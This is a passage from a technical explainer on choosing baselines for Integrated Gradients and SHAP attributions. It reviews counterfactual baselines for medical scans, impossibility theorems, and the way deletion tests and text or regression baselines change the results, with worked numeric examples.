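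The correct answers aren't known for real photographs, so the method relies on the assumption that the simplest account of the network is the right one. Ren and colleagues also list the large amount of computation it requires as a shortcoming. The criterion considers only inputs in which each feature has either its baseline or its actual value, whereas IG uses the values in between.

In another experiment, they started the learning from adversarial images. For one network trained on handwritten digits, the average distance from the original image fell from 2.33 to 0.43. The procedure removed much of the perturbation, but the resulting baseline was close to a picture of a digit. It might similarly turn the altered microscope image into a cleaner picture of a microscope.

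### A realistic counterfactual

Geiger and colleagues think a medical baseline should be realistic and close to the input, not empty. They call a near-zero class score "basic missingness" and add these two requirements to define a stricter condition, "semantic missingness". For a scan that shows a disease, a baseline that meets the stricter condition is a counterfactual (an altered input that leads to a different prediction), in this case a version of the same scan without the disease.

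Geiger and colleagues generate these baselines in two ways. The first method compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier predicts that the patient is healthy, and turns it back into an image. Because this method uses feedback from the classifier, it could in principle produce an adversarial image, so they checked how realistic the images were. The second method adds noise to the scan and removes it with a model that steers the result towards healthy scans, without using the classifier.

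The near-zero condition refers to the logit. In a yes-or-no model, a scan that the classifier confidently calls healthy has a strongly negative logit, so it would satisfy the condition only if the score were a probability.

Two propositions support the proposal. The first concerns a perfect counterfactual, $\text{CF}^*$, which must meet three conditions:

- The prediction for $\text{CF}^*$ is neutral.
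- $\text{CF}^*$ equals the input except in a smallest set $S$ of features that are causally responsible for the prediction.
- The difference between the two outputs depends only on the features in $S$.

If the model is continuously differentiable, IG gives zero to every feature outside $S$, and the attributions within $S$ sum to $F(x) - F(\text{CF}^*)$. By definition, $\text{CF}^*$ matches $x$ outside $S$, so $x_i - \text{CF}^*_i$ is zero there, and the sum then follows from completeness. The same argument applies to any baseline that differs from the input only in some set of features, whether or not those features have anything to do with the disease.

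The second proposition is about imperfect counterfactuals. For any baseline $b$,

$$\|\text{IG}(x; b) - \text{IG}(x; \text{CF}^*)\| \le \left(\frac{L}{2}\,\|x - \text{CF}^*\| + G\right)\|b - \text{CF}^*\|$$

$L$ limits how fast the gradient can change within the triangle formed by $x$, $\text{CF}^*$ and $b$, and the term with $L$ accounts for the change in the average gradients when the baseline moves. $G$ limits the size of each partial derivative along the paths, and its term accounts for the change in the factor $x_i - x_i'$.

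Networks with ReLU units generally violate the first assumption because their gradients jump. Even when both assumptions hold, a baseline closer to $\text{CF}^*$ has a smaller upper bound on its error, but its actual error can still be larger. For example, let $F(a,b) = 10a + b - 1$, with the input $(1,1)$ and the perfect counterfactual $(0,1)$, where $F$ is 0. The ideal attributions are 10 and 0. The baseline $(0.2, 1)$ is 0.2 away from the counterfactual and gives attributions of 8 and 0, an error of 2. The baseline $(0,0)$ is five times as far away but gives 10 and 1, an error of 1.

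In tests on three kinds of medical image, the counterfactual baselines generally placed less attribution outside the diseased regions than standard baselines did. A map scores well on this measure if it highlights only the diseased regions, even if the classifier also relies on something else. Suppose a classifier predicts a disease only when a scan contains both a lesion and the printed label of a particular hospital. Removing the lesion gives a realistic scan that is close to the original and lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.01. But the label is the same in both scans, so it gets no attribution, even though the classifier needs it to predict the disease. A blank baseline would give attribution to both the lesion and the label.

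A result from Geiger and colleagues would fit such a classifier. They computed attributions from a zero baseline, removed those outside the diseased regions, and then erased pixels from the images in the order given by the remaining attributions. If only the diseased regions mattered, the classifier's confidence should have fallen quickly, but it didn't consistently do so. They suggest that the classifier may use information from outside those regions or that the erasures may have distorted the images, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

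The features responsible for a prediction may also have no connection with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that both IG and counterfactual explanations can give importance to suppressor variables, which it defines as having no statistical association with the target. For example, one sensor might record a heartbeat plus electrical noise, and another only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so changing the second reading changes the prediction, even though that reading contains no information about the patient's heart.

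A counterfactual baseline is the better choice when a doctor wants to know how a scan differs from a healthy one, if the generator is good. However, it must be generated separately for each input, and it assigns no credit to features the two scans share. A blank baseline is the same for every input and can assign credit to everything in the image, but it may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

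### Paths through unfamiliar inputs

IG also depends on the network's behaviour between the baseline and the input. The points in between can be unrealistic even when both ends are realistic. For example, the midpoint between two patients' chest X-rays is a double exposure with two sets of ribs. In the molecule network of Sundararajan and colleagues, each atom has a 1 for its own type and a 0 for every other type. On the path from the zero baseline, a carbon atom's value for carbon passes through fractions such as 0.3, which no real atom has.

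Shapley values mix features of the input with features of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that some of these mixtures are so different from the training data that the attributions contain artefacts. The path used by IG carries a similar risk.

Training constrains a network mainly where there are data. Suppose all realistic inputs are close to $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$. Let $m = (a+b)/2$, and compare the models

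$$F = m, \qquad G = m + 6c\,(a - b)\,m(1 - m)$$

where $c$ is any constant. The two models have the same outputs and the same gradients at both points. On the straight path between them, $a = b$, so their outputs are equal all the way along as well. But the gradients differ in the middle of the path. With the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives 0.5 to each feature for $F$, and $0.5 + c$ and $0.5 - c$ for $G$. If $c = 1$, these are 1.5 and −0.5. The baseline score is zero in both models, and a plot of the output along the path wouldn't reveal the difference.

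A counterfactual close to the input shortens the path, and Geiger and colleagues argue that such a path is more likely to stay among realistic images. Ren and colleagues warn against judging realism by eye, since an image that looks strange to people can still produce normal features in the network. Researchers still know little about how much unrealistic intermediate images harm attributions in practice.

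### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to reveal how a model behaves near the input. Such methods include IG and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. The proof assumes a moderately rich class of models, containing functions that behave one way near the input and another way farther off, as piecewise linear functions can. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. Someone who uses the attributions to infer the model's behaviour may then do no better than random guessing.

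Even for a model with one feature, completeness doesn't determine whether raising the feature slightly will increase or decrease the output. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 10. The first model returns $t/10$ for every value $t$. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at $t = 0$ to 1.2 at $t = 8$, then falls by 0.1 for each further unit, so it returns 1 at the input. Completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, but raising the feature slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. Because the attributions are equal, any rule that guesses the direction from the attribution must be wrong for one of the models.

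Both models score exactly zero at the baseline, so choosing a baseline with a near-zero prediction doesn't avoid the problem. The attribution of 1 correctly describes the change from 0 to 10, but the user wanted to know about a change from 10 to 10.5.

The distinction matters for recourse, the task of finding which change would reverse a decision, such as a rejected loan application. A large negative attribution for income doesn't show that a higher income would help the applicant. The theorem also applies to spurious features, which a model uses even though they shouldn't affect its answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then running the model repeatedly on inputs suited to that task. Here, two runs at 10.5 return 1.05 and 0.95, which answers the question.

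### Replies to the theorem

The theorem limits what one can infer from IG's attributions. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is too broad because IG is both complete and linear. Their own view, that attributions are meaningful only relative to the choices behind them, is easier to defend.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is more dismissive, calling the result unsurprising because one shouldn't expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. That is fair, but people use these attributions mostly on highly non-linear models. The paper then proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that attribute the output to groups of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also deals with correlated features,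 but its theorem is about rankings.

Because SHAP and IG depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes attributions based on how much the output varies near the input. These are better suited to questions about small changes, but they don't divide up the difference in output between the input and a distant baseline.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, attribute the negative result to very general assumptions about the model. They consider methods that are complete for a fixed baseline, linear, and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. For a smooth model, the attributions from any such method equal

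$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,(x_i - x_i')$$

plus a remainder, where $x_0$ can be any chosen point, including the input. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the attributions, the length of the remainder is at most $L_x n M / 2$. $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, $n$ is the number of features, and $L_x$ measures how strongly the attributions react to changes in the model.

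In a nearly linear model, the slope at the input therefore almost determines the attributions, and one can infer the slope from them. This does not contradict the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because its conditions allow sharp bends like the one at $t = 8$. The bound is little reassurance for an image classifier, because it grows with the number of features and such networks can curve sharply.

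Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness is too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start with functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, assign attributions to them, and build other models as sums of these functions. In one version with two features, the attribution of $a$ is the average output when $a$ keeps its actual value and $b$ ranges evenly from 0 to 1. This needs no baseline input, but the attributions no longer add up to the output. For $F(a,b) = a + b$ at $(1,1)$, each feature gets 1.5, so the attributions total 3, while the output is 2.

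## How much do attributions change when the baseline changes?

Attributions can change completely with the baseline, even for the same model and input. In the IG formula, the baseline sets both the factor $x_i - x_i'$, which multiplies each feature's average gradient, and the start of the path along which IG measures those gradients.

### Features that match the baseline

IG gives zero attribution to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, because $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale. With a black baseline, IG doesn't highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

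Suppose a whale detector looks at only two pixels, one on the body with brightness $d$ and one on a white patch with brightness $w$:

$$F(d, w) = w(1 - d)$$

Its output is 1 for a black body and a white patch, $(0,1)$, and falls to 0 if the body turns white or the patch turns black.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Attribution of body | Attribution of patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
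| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The detector needs both pixels, but the black baseline gives all the credit to the patch and the white baseline gives it all to the body. Both baselines score exactly zero. The grey baseline splits the credit evenly, but its attributions add up to only three quarters of the output.

One can defend this behaviour on the grounds that a missing feature shouldn't get credit, but the black pixels of a whale aren't missing.

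The same article describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, IG with an all-zero baseline attributes none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar. The near-zero check would probably reveal this problem, because the baseline has the same fatal reading. For example, if the model predicts a risk of 0.90 for the baseline and 0.95 for the patient, the attributions sum to only 0.05. The check doesn't reveal the problem for the whale, because a black image can easily score near zero for "killer whale".

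### Different gradients along the path

Changing the baseline can also change the attribution of a feature whose own baseline value stays the same. In the earlier model, $F(a,b) = \text{sigmoid}(4a + 2b - 4)$ with the input $(1,1)$, feature $a$ has a baseline value of 0 in both $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but its attribution is 0.575 with the first baseline and 0.762 with the second.

The difference comes from the average gradient along each path. The path from $(0,1)$ takes the logit from −2 to 2, a range where the sigmoid is steep. The path from $(0,0)$ starts at a logit of −4, so it includes a flatter stretch that lowers the average.

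In a linear model, changing one feature's baseline value affects only that feature's attribution, because the gradients are the same everywhere. The attribution is $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ is its value and $x_i'$ is its baseline value. Its sign can still change with the baseline. For example, a grey pixel with brightness 0.5 and weight 2 gets +1 with a black baseline (brightness 0) and −1 with a white one (brightness 1).

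### A new total or a new division?

Changing the baseline can change the size of the attributions without changing how the credit is divided. In the sigmoid model, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ lowers the attribution of $a$ from 0.575 to 0.408 and that of $b$ from 0.288 to 0.204. Both fall by 29%, and $a$ still gets two thirds of the total. The attributions are smaller only because the baseline score rose from 0.018 to 0.269. A heatmap scaled to its largest value would look the same for both baselines.

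Dividing each attribution by $F(x) - F(x')$ before comparing baselines separates the two effects, provided that this difference isn't close to zero. This requires the baseline scores, which studies of baseline choice rarely report. Most of these studies judge attributions by how they rank the features. Shrinking every attribution by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, so a different result on a ranking test means that the ranking has changed, but doesn't show whether either baseline had a near-zero score.

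### Alternatives to a single colour

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers four other baselines for photographs, and each has its own fault.

The maximum distance baseline sets every pixel to the allowed value farthest from its actual value. With brightness between 0 and 1, a pixel below 0.5 gets a baseline of 1 and a pixel above 0.5 gets 0. Every pixel therefore differs from its baseline by at least 0.5. But the result is a stark negative of the photograph, so it represents missing information poorly because it contains a lot of information about the image. The baseline also treats similar pixels very differently. For two neighbours with brightness 0.49 and 0.51, the average gradients are multiplied by −0.51 and +0.51, so if the gradients are equal, the attributions have opposite signs.

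A blurred copy of the image removes detail in a way that looks natural to people. However, each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its surroundings, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes. IG therefore tends to favour edges and fine texture over plain areas such as a clear sky. If the blur is light, an elephant is still recognisable, so the baseline's score may be far from zero.

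A uniform noise baseline gives each pixel a random value from the allowed range, so some values will be close to the actual ones by chance. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, all with brightness 0.5, about 5,000 of the 50,176 random values will be within 0.05 of the true value. Those pixels will have small attributions because of the random draw, regardless of what the picture shows.

Gaussian noise centred on the photograph has the same problem, and it also requires choosing a standard deviation. When the standard deviation is small, the baseline is a slightly grainy copy of the photograph and probably gets almost the same score, which leaves little for the attributions to explain. As it grows, clipping the values to the allowed range makes the baseline more and more like uniform noise.

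Averaging attributions over many noise images reduces the effect of chance matches, but one still has to decide what kind of noise to use.

The article uses a deletion test to compare these baselines on 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels and tracks the logit of the correct class, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. Uniform noise and a set of training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. When the test replaced a box around the centre of mass of the attributions, all the baselines did about the same, and only slightly better than random. This is probably because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

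The settings limit what one can conclude. Every method used 500 samples, although distributions of baselines generally need more samples to converge than constant baselines, and the amounts of blur and Gaussian noise were somewhat arbitrary. The article plots the output rising from near zero along example paths, but it doesn't compare the scores of the different baselines.

Choosing the baseline whose heatmap looks best can mislead. The article tests this approach with a network that classifies handwritten digits, using images altered so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct digit. The network was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a neat outline of the digit that looked more convincing than the correct attribution to the corner.

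### Baselines for tables of data

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) asked whether these findings also apply to tabular data, where zero may just be the code for one of several categories.

They used five datasets, ranging from 1,993 to 50,000 rows and from 11 to 561 features. The datasets covered movement sensors, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam, and COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They computed attributions with IG, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. They used one version of SHAP to explain a support vector machine classifier, and the other three methods to explain a neural network with one hidden layer.

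For each method, they compared constant, maximum distance, blurred, Gaussian, uniform and expectation baselines. The expectation baseline is the average of a sample of training rows. Blurring requires neighbouring features, but the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary, so they averaged the blurred baseline across 1,000 random column orders.

They then replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. No baseline was best everywhere, but the constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines often did well. Uniform noise and maximum distance often did little better than a random baseline, if at all, although uniform noise had done well on photographs.

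Haug and colleagues suggest that a good baseline should resemble the data. Choosing each column's value at random can create an unrealistic row, and the most distant row may be an outlier. Their preprocessing could explain one of the results more simply. They rescaled the continuous columns to have a mean of zero, so a constant baseline of zero equals the average on those columns and is very similar to the expectation baseline. The same zero baseline could behave quite differently on unscaled data.

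On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well, possibly because removing the main features destroys so much information that the test can't distinguish between rankings. These results come from small models, and Haug and colleagues present them as a basis for further work. They published F1 curves but not the baselines' scores.

### Measurements on newer methods

The effect on IG is large in a test from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which used 500 ImageNet photographs and the image classifier ResNet18. The test measure, DiffID, is the difference between two scores:

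- The insertion score starts with none of the photograph's pixels and restores them from the highest-ranked to the lowest. A good ranking makes the network's confidence rise quickly, so a high score is better.
- The deletion score starts with the photograph and removes pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes confidence fall quickly, so a low score is better.

In the paper's main ImageNet comparison, IG with a zero baseline had an insertion score of 0.256 and a deletion score of 0.097 on ResNet18, which gives a DiffID of 0.159. The separate test of baselines gave these results, with higher scores better:

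| Method | Zero baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Guided IG changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first instead of following a straight line. Spectral IG, which the paper proposes, adds the broad structures in $x - x'$ first and the fine detail later. Both satisfy completeness, so for a given baseline their attributions add up to the same total as those of ordinary IG.

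Changing from a zero to a blurred baseline nearly doubled ordinary IG's score. Spectral IG varied least, which supports the paper's claim that it is less sensitive to the baseline. But its lead over IG depended heavily on the baseline, falling from 0.189 with zero to 0.053 with mean colour and 0.010 with blur. Guided IG did best with mean colour. The paper's main comparison uses a zero baseline for all three methods. IG did worst with that baseline, so the comparison shows Spectral IG's lead over IG at its largest.

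Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested twelve baselines with their own method, ERIG. It divides the path into small steps and shares out the change in output at each step:

$$\text{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)} \, \delta f^{(k)}$$

Here $\delta f^{(k)}$ is the change in output at step $k$. The weights $w_i^{(k)}$ come from a softmax over the squared gradients, so pixels with larger gradients get larger weights. The weights at each step sum to one, so the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, as with IG. But the formula has no factor $x_i - x_i'$, so a black pixel can get credit even with a black baseline.

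The table shows results for some of the baselines on two image classifiers, the transformer EVA-02 and the older convolutional network ResNet101. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover. Higher is better in every column.

| Baseline | EVA-02 insertion | EVA-02 overlap | ResNet101 insertion | ResNet101 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
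| Zeros | 0.591 | 0.132 | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| Ones | 0.587 | 0.121 | 0.492 | 0.157 |
| Mean colour | 0.591 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.156 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.097 | 0.478 | 0.154 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.457 | 0.158 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.598 | 0.052 | 0.447 | 0.164 |

The constant baselines gave similar results on these measures. This is weak evidence about ordinary IG, because ERIG leaves out the factor that makes IG insensitive to pixels of the baseline colour. Even with ERIG, one constant baseline, a random colour for each image, made the attributions on ResNet101 roughly a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in the input, but it had no such effect on EVA-02.

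The effect of a noise baseline depended on the network and the measure. On EVA-02, uniform noise improved the insertion score by 4.5% but reduced the overlap with the object by 31%. On ResNet101, it lowered the insertion score by 7% but gave the best overlap of all twelve baselines. Gaussian noise reduced the overlap by about three quarters on EVA-02 and hardly affected it on ResNet101.

Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons with other methods still hold because all the methods use the same baseline. The Spectral IG results give reason to doubt this, since changing the shared baseline greatly altered the gaps between methods and once changed which method came first. Both papers test their authors' own methods, and neither comparison of baselines lists the baselines' own scores.

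### Deletion tests have a baseline too

A deletion test replaces the pixels it removes with some other value. That value is itself a baseline, and attributions computed with a similar baseline tend to score better on the test.

For a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$, no ranking of features gets a better deletion score than IG's ranking when the IG baseline equals the test's replacement value $r$. Replacing feature $i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is also the IG attribution of feature $i$ with baseline $r$. The deletion score adds up the outputs after each replacement, so the best order makes the largest reductions first, and this is the order in which IG ranks the features.

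For $f(a,b) = 3a + 2b$, the output at the input $(0.6, 0.8)$ is 3.4. A black baseline of $(0,0)$ gives attributions of 1.8 for $a$ and 1.6 for $b$, so $a$ ranks first. A grey baseline of $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives 0.3 and 0.6, so $b$ ranks first.

| Replacement value | Output after replacing $a$ first | Output after replacing $b$ first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | From the black baseline |
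| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | From the grey baseline |

Each baseline wins the test that uses its own value. Neither result shows which baseline gives the better explanation.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the replacement value is zero, the best ranking comes from gradient times input or any method that orders the features of a linear model the same way. Such methods include IG with a zero baseline and occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time.

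They also consider a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing its value. They conclude that the best ranking then puts the largest weights first regardless of the pixel values, as a plain gradient does. The proof seems to have the order backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the expected output. In the example above, adding noise to $a$ first gives expected outputs of 4.9 and then 5.9, while starting with $b$ gives 4.4 and then 5.9. Starting with $b$, which has the smaller weight, therefore gives the lower deletion score. Their broader point still holds, since the best order depends on what the test does to the pixels.

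Picard and colleagues found a similar dependence in real networks. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The replacements included constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies.

Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. An insertion test starts with an image whose pixels have all been replaced, so many of its early images are unlike the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from such images. Methods may therefore score well mostly by quickly restoring something that resembles the training data.

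Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't solve the problem. According to the Spectral IG paper, this difference cancels distributional biases, but when Picard and colleagues tested a measure of the same form with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, the rankings still varied. In the linear example, ranking $a$ first gives a higher difference than ranking $b$ first when the replacement value is 0 (3.6 against 3.2), but a lower one when it is 0.5 (0.6 against 1.2).

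Picard and colleagues also ran a network on images made entirely of replacement values. They argue that a replacement without information should give nearly equal logits for all classes. But their ResNet50V2 gave high probabilities to particular classes for some of the eight images. If used as IG baselines, those images would fail the near-zero check for the favoured classes, though they could pass for most of the 1,000 classes. The results cover only the five highest-scoring classes for each image, so the baseline scores for the other classes are not available.

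Filling a removed region with realistic generated content can make a correct attribution look wrong. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and the attribution correctly highlights the snow. If the test removes the snow and an image generator fills the gap, the generator will probably paint in more snow, and the network's confidence won't fall.

Picard and colleagues search for an image that produces only zeros at the input to the network's last layer. The optimisation may not find an exact solution, but if it does, the logits equal the last layer's biases. The resulting images looked very different from one network to another. They removed information more effectively than the standard replacements and were less unusual as inputs to the network.

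Retraining the network after removing the highest-ranked pixels avoids testing it on a kind of image it has never seen, but it also changes the model. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only one, the retrained network can switch to the other. Its accuracy then stays high, which can make a correct attribution for the original network look wrong.

Until there is a better test, anyone comparing baselines should try several replacement values and report the results for each one separately. If a baseline does best only when the replacement value matches it, there is little evidence in its favour.

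### Zero, padding and mask-token baselines for text

For language models, three baselines are easy to construct. The first replaces every word vector with zeros. The second uses the vector of the padding token, which is added to short sentences so that every sentence in a batch has the same length. The third uses the vector of the mask token, which stands in for missing words when a model is trained to guess them.

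Suppose a sentiment model adds up a contribution from each word vector. "Excellent" contributes 5 and "film" contributes 1, so the output is 6. A padding vector contributes 0.5 and a mask vector contributes 2.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Attribution of "excellent" | Attribution of "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Padding vectors | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mask vectors | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

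Each baseline uses the same vector in both positions, so changing the baseline shifts both attributions by the same amount. Their order stays the same, but "film" goes from raising the score to lowering it. In a transformer, the words also affect one another, so the order of the attributions can change.

The black whale problem, where an input automatically gets zero attribution because it matches the baseline, is less common with words. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of all the numbers in its vector, so it is automatically zero only if the whole vector equals the baseline vector.

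None of the three baselines is an ordinary sentence. Padding appears in training, but models are normally set to ignore it, and results may depend on whether that setting stays on while computing IG. Some software also sets the padding vector to zeros, which makes the padding and zero baselines identical. Mask tokens also appear in training, but only among real words. BERT, for example, was trained on text with about 15% of the tokens selected for prediction, so a sentence made entirely of masks is very different from its training data. Models that only predict the next word often have no mask token.

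These baselines can have very different scores, so most words could get smaller attributions with one baseline than with another even if each word's share of the total stayed the same.

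## What can be done when no suitable baseline has a near-zero prediction?

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, instead of a class. The near-zero condition often fails for these models because zero may be an arbitrary point on the scale.

Suppose a weather model predicts a high of 31 °C for tomorrow and 24 °C for a baseline in which every input is set to its long-run average. By completeness, the attributions sum to 7 °C. They explain why tomorrow's forecast is warmer than the baseline's, but they don't explain the other 24 °C.

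| Scale | Forecast | Baseline score | Sum of attributions | Share of the output left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 31 | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Fahrenheit | 87.8 | 75.2 | 12.6 | 86% |
| Kelvin | 304.15 | 297.15 | 7 | 98% |

The last column depends on the temperature unit, although the weather and the comparison are the same in every row. A baseline with a prediction of 0 °C would pass the near-zero check in Celsius, but in kelvin its prediction would be 273.15 and the attributions would leave out 90% of the output.

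Prices, rainfall and energies have a true zero, so a near-zero prediction has a fixed meaning for these quantities, but it may still be an unhelpful comparison. For example, few people who ask why a house costs \$520,000 want its price compared with zero.

### Stating the baseline score

The simplest remedy is to keep the baseline and print its score next to the attributions. If the sea temperature contributes 4.5 degrees, the wind 3.5 and the cloud cover −1, the explanation reads

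$$31 = 24 + 4.5 + 3.5 - 1$$

The attributions still add up to only 7 degrees, but readers won't mistake them for a breakdown of all 31. Subtracting 24 from the output would leave the three attributions unchanged, as subtracting any constant would, but it would hide the baseline's prediction, which the reader needs.

SHAP explanations have this layout, and the constant is called the base value in SHAP software. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $v(\varnothing)$, the model's expected output when no feature values are known.

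Attributions are usually better given in degrees than as percentages. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, point out that attributions satisfying completeness have the same unit as the prediction, which makes them more useful than attributions of an abstract class score. Percentages can also become very large when the forecast is close to the baseline score. If the baseline score were 24 °C and the forecast 24.2 °C, with the wind contributing 3 degrees and the clouds −2.8, the wind would account for 1,500% of the difference.

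To attribute the 24 °C as well, one can run IG a second time, from a more distant baseline to the average state. If the model predicts 0 °C for the distant baseline, the two sets of attributions together sum to 31 °C. Because the combined path bends at the average state, these attributions generally differ from those along a straight line from the distant baseline to the input.

### Averaging over a baseline distribution

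One can also avoid relying on any single baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist. In one of their examples, a linear model uses height, weight and gender, and its prediction is 10 lower for men than for women. With a baseline of zero, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1, because zero then represents a woman.

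An average baseline removes the dependence on coding. With equal numbers of men and women, gender gets −5 under either code. But this baseline is half man and half woman, which matches nobody in the data. Comparing the man with each real person instead uses only possible baselines. Gender then gets 0 against every man and −10 against every woman, which again averages to −5.

Expected gradients, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* credits to Erion and colleagues, applies this idea to IG. For baselines drawn from a distribution $D$,

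$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\text{IG}_i(x; x')\big]$$

where $\text{IG}_i(x; x')$ is the ordinary IG attribution with baseline $x'$. The total follows from completeness for each baseline separately:

$$\sum_i \text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x) - F(x')\big] = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big]$$

When attributions are averaged over several baselines, the constant is the mean of the baseline scores, which isn't the same as the score of the mean baseline. For $F(x) = x^2$ with the baselines −1 and 1, the mean score is 1, but the mean baseline is 0, and its score is 0. At the input 3, averaging the attributions gives 8, while using the mean baseline gives 9.

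If $D$ is the training data, the constant is the model's average prediction on those data. For a well-fitted weather model, this average is close to the average temperature, so averaging doesn't bring the constant near zero. For a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, the average probability of each class should be close to 0.001, so the mean baseline score is near zero even if no single blank image has a suitable score. With two equally common classes, the mean score is about 0.5.

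In practice, each sample uses a new baseline $x'^j$ and a new random position $\alpha^j$ on the path, so it needs only one gradient:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_i - x_i'^j)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'^j + \alpha^j(x - x'^j)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The computed sum therefore also has a sampling error. Halving that error takes about four times as many samples, whereas halving the integration error of ordinary IG takes about twice as many steps.

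The most common form of SHAP works in the same way. Chen and colleagues explain that it equals the average of Baseline Shapley attributions over baselines drawn from the data, so its base value is also the average prediction. Other forms draw the missing features from other distributions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight:

- Two use a single baseline, either zero or the mean.
- One draws each missing feature evenly from its whole range.
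- Two draw from the data, either taking the missing features together from one row or taking each from a different row.
- One draws from rows that resemble the input in the features that are present.
- Two use inputs for which the model gives a different or specified output.

Drawing missing features from similar rows can divide the total differently than drawing them from all rows, even though both methods have the same base value. When no feature is known, there are no values to match, so both methods average the prediction over all rows. The distributions they draw from differ only once some features are known.

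The last group lets the user choose the base value more or less directly. If the weather model's background contains only days with forecasts between 16 and 18 °C, the base value must lie in that range, so the attributions for tomorrow must sum to between 13 and 15 degrees.

This choice may not make much difference to the people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made yes-or-no decisions about risk with and without explanations. None of the eight forms of explanation improved the analysts' performance, but explanations consistently raised their confidence. The reviews concern classifiers for tabular data, so they offer no direct evidence about forecasts of quantities.

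### What an average can hide

Averaging can also make an important feature look irrelevant. Suppose the model forecasts 15 °C for a spring day, and the baseline distribution consists of one winter day and one summer day.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Attribution of day length | Attribution of wind | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter day | 5 | +8 | +2 | 10 |
| Summer day | 21 | −8 | +2 | −6 |
| Average | 13 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

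The averages satisfy completeness, since 15 − 13 = 2. They make it look as if day length doesn't matter and the wind explains everything, although day length has the larger effect in both comparisons. Its effects in the two comparisons cancel because the spring day is longer than the winter day and shorter than the summer day.

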